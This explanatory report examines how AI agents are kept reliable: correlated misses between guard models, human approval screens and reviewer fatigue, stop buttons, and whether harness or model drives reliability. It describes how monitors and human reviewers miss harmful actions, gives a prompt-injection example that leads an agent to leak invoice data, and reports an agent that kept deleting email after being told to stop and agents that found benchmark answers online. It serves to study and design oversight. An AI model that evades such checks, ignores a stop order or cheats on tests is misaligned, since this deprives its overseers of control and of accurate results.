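P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)
```

Suppose two guards, A and B, each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If B is as likely to catch the actions A missed as any others, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent of harmful actions get past both. But if B misses half of what A missed, 0.10 × 0.50 = 5 percent do. The benefit of adding a second guard therefore depends on how often both miss the same actions, which can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.

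Yang (2026) measured this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 560 actions that a guard should block. Four language models judged the actions, and 174 rules checked the text of each action for dangerous patterns.

| Pair | Misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

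The judges in the first row were both Claude models, and each missed about half of what the other missed, as in the example. Using judges from different developers did little to reduce this overlap. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with those of the Claude and GPT judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses did with each other.

Pairing a judge with rules worked almost as well as it would if their errors were independent. But nobody was trying to get past the guards, and the project's developers had tuned the rules on some of the same actions. The rules missed more than half of the harmful actions in a cloud-systems collection they weren't written for. Every guard missed most of the risky commands in another team's collection, and the rules and judges missed many of the same ones.

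Improving one guardrail doesn't necessarily help a combination of guardrails catch more. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the miss rate of the rules alone fell from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, counting an action sent to a person for review as a miss. But the added rules caught nothing that three judges together had missed.

Two judges can miss the same bad action for several reasons. They may lack the same information. If a customer writes, "Your manager agreed on the phone to refund my lamp as well," two judges that read the ticket but have no access to the phone records may both accept her claim, even if they come from different developers. Models trained on much the same text and feedback also tend to accept the same claims. Finally, some actions are hard to judge, and any guard is more likely to get them wrong. Yang attributes between 32 and 62 percent of the excess joint misses to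 difficulty, depending on how he measures it, and can't identify the cause of the rest.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found shared errors in a simpler task, choosing the better of two answers. They express the effect as the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

```
n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges built from small open-weight models, ρ was 0.206, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

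*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and that models from the same developer share even more. But Hossain and colleagues found hardly any such difference between frontier judges from the same developer and those from different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different types of judge made the same mistakes. It suggests shared training and overly literal reading as possible reasons, though its data can't separate them.

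The earlier advice to check an agent with another developer's model still holds, but the shop shouldn't count two such guards as independent. It would gain more from one model judge and one set of rules, or from two guards with access to different facts. Auto mode takes the second approach, since its action judge never reads the tool results that its injection classifier scans. Anthropic argues that getting past both is much harder than getting past either one, but gives no figure for how often both fail.

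However, greater independence among judges doesn't always make their verdict more accurate. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, mixing frontier judges with small open-weight ones more than doubled the number of effective judges. A majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5 percent of the time, but the three frontier models from different developers reached 93.3 percent without the small models.

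### What a model guard costs

A guard takes longer the more it reads and reasons. *Persona Guardrail* reports that 90 percent of its checks finish within 100 milliseconds, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per check. The reasoning guard in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* reads about 2,100 tokens per decision and typically takes 3.6 seconds. Rules in code, such as AgentSpec's, take milliseconds. For the shop, 3.6 seconds before each refund hardly matters, but a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls would take many minutes longer if such a guard checked each one.

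Sequence monitors have the most text to process. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that a typical Claude Code session exceeds 100,000 tokens, so rereading all of it at every step is slow and expensive. The shop could run a monitor only at every tenth step, but the agent might then pay the customer before the monitor raises an alarm. Scores can hide late alarms. The main safety score in *DreamGuard* (2026) counts an unsafe run as a success for the guard if the guard intervenes at any point before the run ends, even if the harm has already happened.

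A stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless runs. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compared a guard that blocked only at its most serious warning level with the same guard set to block at lower levels too. The stricter setting cut successful attacks from 19.6 to 3.2 percent but raised the share of harmless runs blocked from 3.6 to 14.6 percent. The false alarm rate also depends on the stage at which the guard checks. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of safe robot tasks at the perception stage and 18.4 percent at the planning stage.

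Many false alarms come from guards mistaking suspicious surroundings for a harmful action. *StepGuard* (2026) reviewed 307 false alarms from its own guard, and in about a quarter of them the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely. For example, the refund agent could ignore hidden instructions in a malicious ticket and refund only the broken mug, and a guard like this might still block the payment. The guard's 268 misses were more varied, and included misunderstandings of what a tool does and harm that built up over several steps.

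Even small changes in how a guard runs can alter its error rates. Yang collected judgements twice from what the records list as the same version of Claude Sonnet, using different prompts and a different session the second time. The model raised 6 false alarms on 379 harmless actions the first time and 76 the second. He also found that the provider had switched one judge to another model version in 50 of 112 batches, and usually the only sign was the record of which model had answered. An organization that relies on a model guard therefore has to log the version and keep testing the guard on its own labelled examples.

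A model guard can also be misled by what it reads. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues and by Apollo Research, such guards approved some harmful actions. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees. The 100-dollar limit should therefore stay in code, while the model guard reads the emails, which no simple rule could check. The shop also has to decide what happens when the guard's model is unavailable. *AgentTrust* recommends that guards fail safe, which here would mean holding the email until the guard is working again or a clerk has read it.

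## Human approval and interruption

When the harness holds a refund or an email, a clerk makes the final decision. The shop has to choose how often to ask the clerk, when in the run to ask, and what to show them.

### Four ways to involve a person

An agent can ask a person to approve each action, pausing before every call that changes something. It can instead submit a whole plan, which the person accepts or rejects before the run starts. Under escalation, the agent takes routine actions without asking and requests approval only for high-stakes ones. It can also work without asking for approval while a person watches and can interrupt it.

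| Arrangement | At the shop | What the clerk needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The clerk approves every refund and every email | The ticket, the order, the exact amount, earlier refunds to this customer and the full text of the email |
| Approval of the plan | The clerk approves one refund and one email before either happens | Every step, the limit on each, and anything the agent will fill in later |
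| Escalation | The clerk decides only on refunds above 100 dollars | The same facts as for a single action, and the reason for the hold |
| Watching and interrupting | Runs go ahead, and the clerk can stop any of them | Actions as they happen, running totals, and which payments the clerk can still cancel |

Suppose the shop settles 200 tickets a day, each with one refund and one email. Approving every action takes a clerk 400 decisions a day. Approving one plan per ticket takes 200, but the clerk can't check the email's wording because it hasn't been written yet. Escalating only the cases that a rule flags takes far fewer decisions, but the clerk never sees a refund that the rule wrongly classifies as routine.

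Watching an agent live works badly for payments because the money is sent before the clerk has read the line on the screen. The shop could have the payment system hold each refund for ten minutes so that the clerk has time to cancel it. Oversight was easier for the 17 developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 12 of them from one company. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they could skip live monitoring and review the work afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise the run itself because reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors.

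### What users do with approval requests

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93 percent, and neither source gives the number of requests counted. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent were harmful, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests they read plans more closely, though they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

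Many users let agents run for whole sessions without approvals, and they do so more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common over that range, rising from 5 percent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's start and its next stop) to around 9 percent.

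Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, users stepped in most often to supply technical context or corrections (32 percent), then because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent).

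A sandbox can reduce the number of permission requests without removing human approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut these requests by 84 percent in the company's internal use. The agent still needs permission to reach anything outside the sandbox. The figure doesn't measure whether staff read the remaining requests more carefully.

### Does a person in the loop make an agent safe?

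The usual argument for human approval can be set out like this:

1. The person sees the facts that reveal whether an action is harmful.
2. The person has time to consider them.
3. The person can understand them.
4. The person is willing to refuse.
5. So a harmful action will not go through.

Many approval requests don't tell the user what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the request showed a command but not its effect. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever code that file contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line.

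*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to have better information. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but a planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and only the file's history shows that sending it breaks the user's rule.

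Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact call, the user's rule and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
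| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and the researchers treat their analysis as exploratory. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

Hossain and colleagues based that screen on four principles: quote the user's original rule, show the exact action, state its combined effect with earlier steps, and link every claim to a record. The clerk might read, "This 95-dollar refund would bring the customer's total today to 950 dollars," with links to the earlier tickets. The approval has to apply to that exact call, so if the agent changes the order or the amount afterwards, the harness has to get approval again.

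Reviewers need enough time to answer approval requests. At 33 seconds each, fifty held refunds would take the clerk about 28 minutes a day, which the shop has time for. A developer who gets 300 requests in a day would need almost three hours. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its reports to automatic approval, and describes users who turn it on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

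Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people programming with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the visible tests did not catch. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so the comparison doesn't show that more time would have helped participants find the defects they left unresolved.

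**Understanding.** Participants in the same study missed 43 of 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Python beginners resolved 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a reason for the shop to send held refunds to someone who knows the orders and the refund policy rather than someone who knows the agent.

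A clearer display doesn't guarantee better judgement either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that helped people find errors in an agent's work faster. The interface did not meaningfully improve their verdicts, and it made them more confident when they were wrong.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would. Testers who clicked through requests fastest may also have been more likely to reach 50, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of fatigue.

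In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved 40 percent of the seven unrequested actions. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since 88 percent allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

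Any of the four premises may be false, so the argument doesn't show that human approval makes an agent safe. Approval can make an agent safer, but how much depends on the request and the reviewer. The shop could measure this by occasionally adding fake harmful refund requests to the clerk's queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many the clerk refuses.

### Which actions to ask about

The simplest rule for when to ask for approval is a fixed list of tools, but the same tool can do trivial or serious harm. The clerk has to approve even a 3-dollar refund for a late parcel if `issue_refund` is on the list, and nobody reviews the email promising free mugs before it is sent if `send_email` isn't. Anthropic gives a similar example from programming, where the same upload command can be routine or can leak code, depending on where the code is sent.

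*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they would do if wrong. The code blocks forbidden actions and allows low-risk ones, and everything else goes to a person.

A rough calculation shows why both criteria matter, and why the quality of the review does too:

```
benefit of asking = p × d × c

p = chance that the action is wrong
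d = damage that nobody could undo
c = chance that the reviewer refuses a wrong action
```

Suppose 1 percent of refunds are wrong, the shop can't recover the money, and a clerk spends 33 seconds reviewing each refund, which costs 25 cents. If the clerk catches 75 percent of wrong refunds, asking saves an average of 1.05 dollars on a 140-dollar refund and 15 cents on a 20-dollar refund, so only the larger one is worth asking about. If the clerk catches just 14 percent, as the paid testers did, asking about the larger refund saves about 20 cents, which is less than the clerk's time costs. The calculation leaves out legitimate refunds that the clerk wrongly refuses, which would make asking less worthwhile.

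Few actions are irreversible in most uses. In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic classed 0.8 percent as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model judged each call from its content and context, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. But two of the refund agent's four calls on an ordinary ticket send money or an email, so a rule based only on reversibility would hold every ticket for approval. The shop also has to consider the size of the refund and any promises in the email.

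Human approval also depends on classifying actions correctly, because a misclassified harmful action can bypass the person who is supposed to review it. Yan had a language model assign tools to categories such as spending or deleting. When a rule blocked one category, the system failed to block 14 percent of the tools in that category and mistakenly blocked 4 percent of the tools outside it.

### Would people read fewer requests more carefully?

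Those who favour fewer requests argue that people have limited attention, and that constant routine questions teach them to click "approve". Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent requests and an automatic reviewer they could hardly inspect or control. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents that are worth more when they interrupt less, but the decline among its paid testers supports the concern about fatigue.

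Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, where a model reviews the actions. This was not a controlled comparison, because users could choose their mode and may have used the two for different work.

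Yan's experiment tested more directly whether people decide more carefully when they get fewer approval requests, and it didn't show that they do. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. These participants approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided on all 18. The session was probably too short to produce the fatigue that hundreds of requests might cause, so fewer requests could still help over a working day.

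A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They later approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because their own rules determined which actions they saw.

Fatigue explains only part of the problem. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Fewer requests may prevent the later decline, but the shop also has to make each remaining request easier to judge. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who all had the same number of requests to answer approved fewer than half as many harmful ones with the best screen as with a short description.

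### A stop command outside the loop

These controls work only if a refusal or an interruption takes effect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore includes the ability to stop the agent among its requirements for oversight, and notes that a person who arrives after the consequential change isn't a meaningful control.

If the clerk types "stop" into the conversation, the word becomes more text in the context window. The model reads it only on its next pass and may not obey, as happened with an agent that kept deleting a safety researcher's email. A stop button should instead set a value that the model can't change, which the harness checks at the enforcement point:

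```
if stop_requested(run):
    refuse every further call
    cancel refunds that are still waiting
    end any program the agent has started
    withdraw the run's payment key
    give the clerk a list of what has already happened
```

Withdrawing the key matters because a program that the agent started earlier might otherwise go on making payments without passing through the loop.

Even a stop button that works can be pressed too late. If an agent makes one call per second and the clerk needs 33 seconds to recognise a problem, 33 calls have already run. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches may fail when agents act faster than people can follow, and that some actions may be impossible to undo. The shop therefore needs limits and payment delays as well as a stop button.

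There may be nobody to press the button during an overnight run. If no user is available to step in after repeated denials, Anthropic's auto mode ends the process. The shop could do the same at night and leave any held refunds for the morning.

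## How much reliability comes from the architecture

The shop's budgets, permission rules, model guard and approval queue are part of the harness. A better model might let the shop remove some of them, but it might also make others more important, because a more capable agent can do more with the access it has. Engineers disagree about how much of an agent's reliability comes from the harness, and few tests change the harness while keeping the model the same.

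### The case for architecture

Nowaczyk claims that reliability is "first and foremost, an architectural property". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model's output is uncertain, so some of its proposals will be wrong.
2. Separate components confine a mistake to one part of the system, where engineers can find it.
3. Typed and limited interfaces turn each proposal into either a valid command or an error.
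4. Monitors, budgets and fallbacks stop a small mistake from growing into a harmful series of actions.
5. Without these measures, even the best models behave inconsistently, can't be audited and fail in unfamiliar situations.
6. So reliability depends mainly on the architecture.

The premises about components, interfaces and monitors are plausible, but they show only that architecture helps. The claim that reliability comes "mainly" from the architecture rather than the model depends on the fifth premise. Nowaczyk illustrates that premise with the agent that looks after vehicle batteries, but he doesn't measure how the same model would perform without the architecture.

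His definition of reliability also makes the conclusion easier to reach, because it requires evidence that failures are known, contained and recoverable. A model alone can't provide a payment log or a reversible command, so an agent without such parts is unreliable by this definition, however rarely it makes mistakes. If reliability means only doing the intended thing consistently, a better model in a plain loop might be enough.

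### The case for better models

The opposing view is that planners, critics and reminders make up for things a model does badly, so they become overhead once the model does those things well. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a service whose interfaces stay the same while the harnesses change, because the company expects the assumptions in any harness to become outdated. McAteer (2026) goes further in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, arguing that models keep absorbing the harness's functions through training and that engineers then delete the parts they no longer need.

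One engineer's experience fits this account. *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 3)* (2026) describes chains of fragile, specialised agents in December 2024, a simpler design with an orchestrator and workers in July 2025, and a general-purpose harness by January 2026. The engineer estimates that a generic harness such as Claude Code is often good enough for 90 percent of uses. Rezaeian and colleagues' airline and retail tests also fit, because GPT-5.4 made so few invalid calls that a plan verifier had little to correct.

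But this argument applies only to parts that make up for a model's weaknesses. Even the best model needs an idempotency key to retry a payment safely, for example, because it can't tell from a timeout whether the first attempt went through. *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 3)* also keeps some of the harness, noting that nearly every serious agent now runs in its own sandbox.

The recent history of agents doesn't settle the dispute either. McAteer says agents improved noticeably around the end of 2025 and credits both models and harnesses. He quotes Lukasz Kaiser, who co-invented the network design behind current language models. Kaiser found it hard to say what caused the improvement because the harness, the later stages of training and the underlying models had all changed.

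### Which parts a better model could replace

Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026) take a position between these two in *Agent harness engineering*, an article for the software company Red Hat. They expect capabilities to move into the model, but argue that permissions, sandboxing and policy have to be enforced as infrastructure. This agrees with the earlier argument that any limit that must always hold has to be outside the model.

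For the refund agent, the division might look like this:

| Part | What it does | What a better model would change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in the prompt | Helps the model keep track of its steps | The shop could probably remove it |
| Critic using the same model | Catches some of the agent's slips | It would have fewer slips to catch |
| Idempotency key | Prevents a second payment after a lost reply | Nothing |
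| Permission rule | Blocks refunds on other customers' orders | The agent would break it less often, but attackers would keep trying |
| Sandbox | Limits what the agent's programs can reach | It would have to contain a more capable agent |

A validator is harder to classify because it can both protect the shop and help the agent. When it rejects a refund on an order the shop has already replaced, it prevents a wrong payment and gives the agent the information it needs to continue. The shop might remove the validator because a newer model no longer needs that help, and lose the protection as well.

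The disagreement is also partly about what "harness" means. Red Hat has elsewhere described the sandbox as a separate layer that constrains what the agent can do. If "harness" doesn't include the sandbox, someone can consistently say that harnesses are shrinking and that isolation will remain.

### Measuring reliability apart from average success

Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of settling any ticket correctly. If its runs are independent, the chance that it settles the same ticket correctly eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. Another agent could average 90 percent by always settling nine of ten equally common kinds of ticket correctly and always failing on the tenth. That agent would be much easier to use, because the shop could send the tenth kind to a clerk.

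Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures that capture such differences. They sort them into four groups, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries:

| Group | What it measures | A failure at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs | The same ticket gets a refund in three runs out of five |
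| Robustness | How much accuracy survives reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools | The agent fails when the order database lists its fields in a different order |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | The agent is 95 percent sure of a wrong refund |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | The agent pays 83 dollars for a 38-dollar mug |

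These are four of their formulas, in words:

```
outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p - 1)²
robustness          = accuracy after a change / accuracy before it, at most 1
predictability      = 1 - average of (confidence - outcome)²
safety              = 1 - share of runs with a violation × average severity
```

Here p is the share of repeated runs in which the agent solves a task, and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent that settles each ticket in 90 percent of runs has an outcome consistency of 0.64, while the agent that always fails on the same kind of ticket scores 1.

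Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. If 1 percent of runs caused the most severe kind of harm and the rest caused none, the safety score would still be 0.99. They didn't test attacks, so their safety measure covers only mistakes in ordinary use.

### What newer models improved

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents answered 165 research questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and handled 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent ran every task five times, and again with reworded instructions, changed formats and simulated tool failures.

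Overall reliability improved only slightly over this period, though accuracy rose substantially. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were much better at estimating their own chance of success, and they broke fewer rules. They were not reliably more consistent from run to run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations on the airline tasks.

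The consistency formula may explain part of the slow progress. Suppose an older model fails a task in all five runs and a newer one solves it in three. The consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.04, although the newer model is clearly more useful. Newer models that solve hard tasks only some of the time can therefore score lower on consistency than models that never solve them, so consistency has to be read together with accuracy.

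Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from accuracy because two models that each fail on a tenth of their tasks can behave very differently. They reply to critics who say that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable that this is true only at perfect accuracy, where a model is consistent because it never fails.

These results are evidence against the view that better models automatically make agents consistent. They don't show that a better harness would, because Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark. The researchers plan to test others, including Claude Code and Codex.

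### The same model in different harnesses

A few studies change the harness but keep the same model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On two of the benchmarks, it compared a harness written for that kind of task with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

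The best harness can also depend on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. A team that tests harnesses on only one model could pick the wrong harness for another model.

Harness changes can produce large gains with newer models too. Traefik's *Harness Engineering vs Platform Engineering* (2026) reports that LangChain, a company that makes agent software, raised its coding agent's score by 13.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. LangChain kept the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and changed only the prompts, tools and connecting software. Futurice's *A harness is not "everything that isn't the model"* gives the scores as 52.8 percent before the changes and 66.5 percent after.

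These are all differences in accuracy. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, also counted how often repeated runs succeeded. They tested agents on 30 capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden text on a deliberately vulnerable website. All three of their own designs used GPT-5 and ran three times on each challenge:

| Design | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs out of 90 |
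|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 19 | 12 | 45 |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 |

The extra parts didn't let the agent solve any additional challenges, but they increased the number it solved on every attempt. By Rabanser and colleagues' formula, outcome consistency rises from about 0.79 to 0.91. This is the most direct evidence here that architecture improves reliability in the narrow sense, though the difference is only four challenges out of 30. Changing the model had a larger effect on what the agent could solve, since the executor alone solved only 9 challenges with GPT-4.1.

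Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, also solved 19 challenges, and Bouchari and colleagues conclude that it performs comparably to their own designs. But it ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, and made only one attempt at each challenge. The best GPT-5 design solved about 18 on average in a single attempt. Claude Code may therefore have done slightly better than that design despite the matching totals, though one attempt at each of 30 challenges isn't enough to tell.

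### One agent or several

An architecture can also divide a task among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using the same tools and prompts throughout. In the independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In the other two kinds, agents exchanged messages with each other; one kind also had an orchestrator and the other did not.

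The table shows average success rates, in percent, for the single agent and two of the teams:

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |

Using several agents lowered performance by 0.3 percent relative to the single agent, averaged over all the teams and tasks. That average includes a gain of 81 percent in financial analysis and a loss of 70 percent in Minecraft.

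Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a task divides naturally. In financial analysis, one agent can study company filings while others look into regulation and operations. In a Minecraft example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A multi-agent team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, even though every agent could already see the inventory. A refund ticket is more like the Minecraft task, because the agent has to look up the order before it issues the refund and issue the refund before it writes to the customer.

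They also find that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks, but this rule fits their own benchmarks only loosely. One kind of team raised success on the office tasks from 63 to 66 percent, even though the single agent was already well above the threshold. Teams also brought little benefit on web research and command-line tasks, where the single agent was below it. With only six benchmarks, it's hard to separate the effect of a strong model from the effect of the task, so the rule is weak evidence that better models need less architecture.

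Their statistical model is another reason for caution. A version using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0 percent of the variation in held-out results. Adding measures of how the agents coordinated, the single agent's score and the interactions between all these factors raised this to 37.3 percent. The full version correctly predicted the best design for 87 percent of held-out combinations, but these came from the same six benchmarks.

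Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate.

### Why the gains are hard to attribute

A more elaborate harness often uses more computation, so a gain may come from the extra computation rather than the design. In Kapoor and colleagues' comparisons, the general-purpose harness was less accurate but cost less in 20 of 24 cases. But giving a model more reasoning effort left its accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons. Kim and colleagues tried to control for computation by giving every design the same maximum number of steps in total. Even so, they report that teams of agents needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance.

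Developers can also tune a harness to a benchmark without making it better at other work. If LangChain's engineers kept the changes that raised their Terminal-Bench score, some of the 13.7-point gain may not carry over to new tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found a worse case in a harness supplied with τ-bench, whose built-in examples included tasks from the benchmark. They noticed the leak only after paying for the runs, and dropped the results. In eight cases, an agent cheated without help from the harness by finding the benchmark's answers online.

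Small numbers of tasks and runs leave wide margins of error. If we treat the 30 capture-the-flag challenges as a random sample, Claude Code's 19 successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 45 to 78 percent. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks on each of their two software benchmarks, so one task changes a combination's score by 5 percentage points. Severe failures are even harder to measure because they are rare. Five runs on each of Rabanser and colleagues' 26 airline tasks make 130 runs per model. Even if none caused serious harm, the true rate could still be about 2 percent. The shop would need about 3,000 independent runs without serious harm to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in a thousand.

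Finally, most of these studies measure success, which is a poor measure of safety. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. In their own runs, some agents booked flights with the wrong card. Al-Refai and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness in any of the four engineering fields they surveyed. If an architecture makes an agent safer without raising its success rate, a comparison of success rates will show no effect.

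### An experiment to separate the effects

The shop could measure the effects of model, harness and guardrails by varying each of them separately on a simulated copy of its systems:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Model | An older model, its successor, and one from another developer |
| Harness | A plain loop, a plain loop with extra attempts, and a harness with a planner and a verifier |
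| Guardrails | Recording only, and blocking |

The plain loop with extra attempts should have the same budget as the elaborate harness, to show how much of any gain comes from a larger budget. In recording mode, the guardrails log the calls they would have blocked but let them run. The shop would then know how often each agent attempts something harmful, which blocking can hide. Comparing recording mode with blocking mode would show how much harm the guardrails prevent and how much useful work they stop.

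All the agents should work on the same tickets, including malicious ones and reworded copies of ordinary ones. Someone who didn't build the harnesses should write the tickets after the designs are final. The researchers must also record the exact version of each model, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice. For every combination, they should report successful runs, tickets settled in all eight runs, harmful calls attempted and carried out, harmless calls blocked, cost, and time.

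These choices give 18 combinations. Running each of 200 tickets eight times per combination takes 28,800 runs, which would cost at most about 14,400 dollars at the shop's limit of 50 cents per run. That is affordable for a research group, though probably not for a small shop.

Even this experiment might not give a single figure for how much reliability comes from the architecture. Suppose it produced these invented success rates:

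| | Plain loop | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 80% |
| Newer model | 85% | 88% |

Moving from the older model in a plain loop to the newer model in the elaborate harness adds 28 points. The harness adds 20 of those points if the shop improves it first, but only 3 if the shop replaces the model first. Because the harness's contribution depends on the order of the changes, the gain can't be attributed mostly to the harness or mostly to the model.

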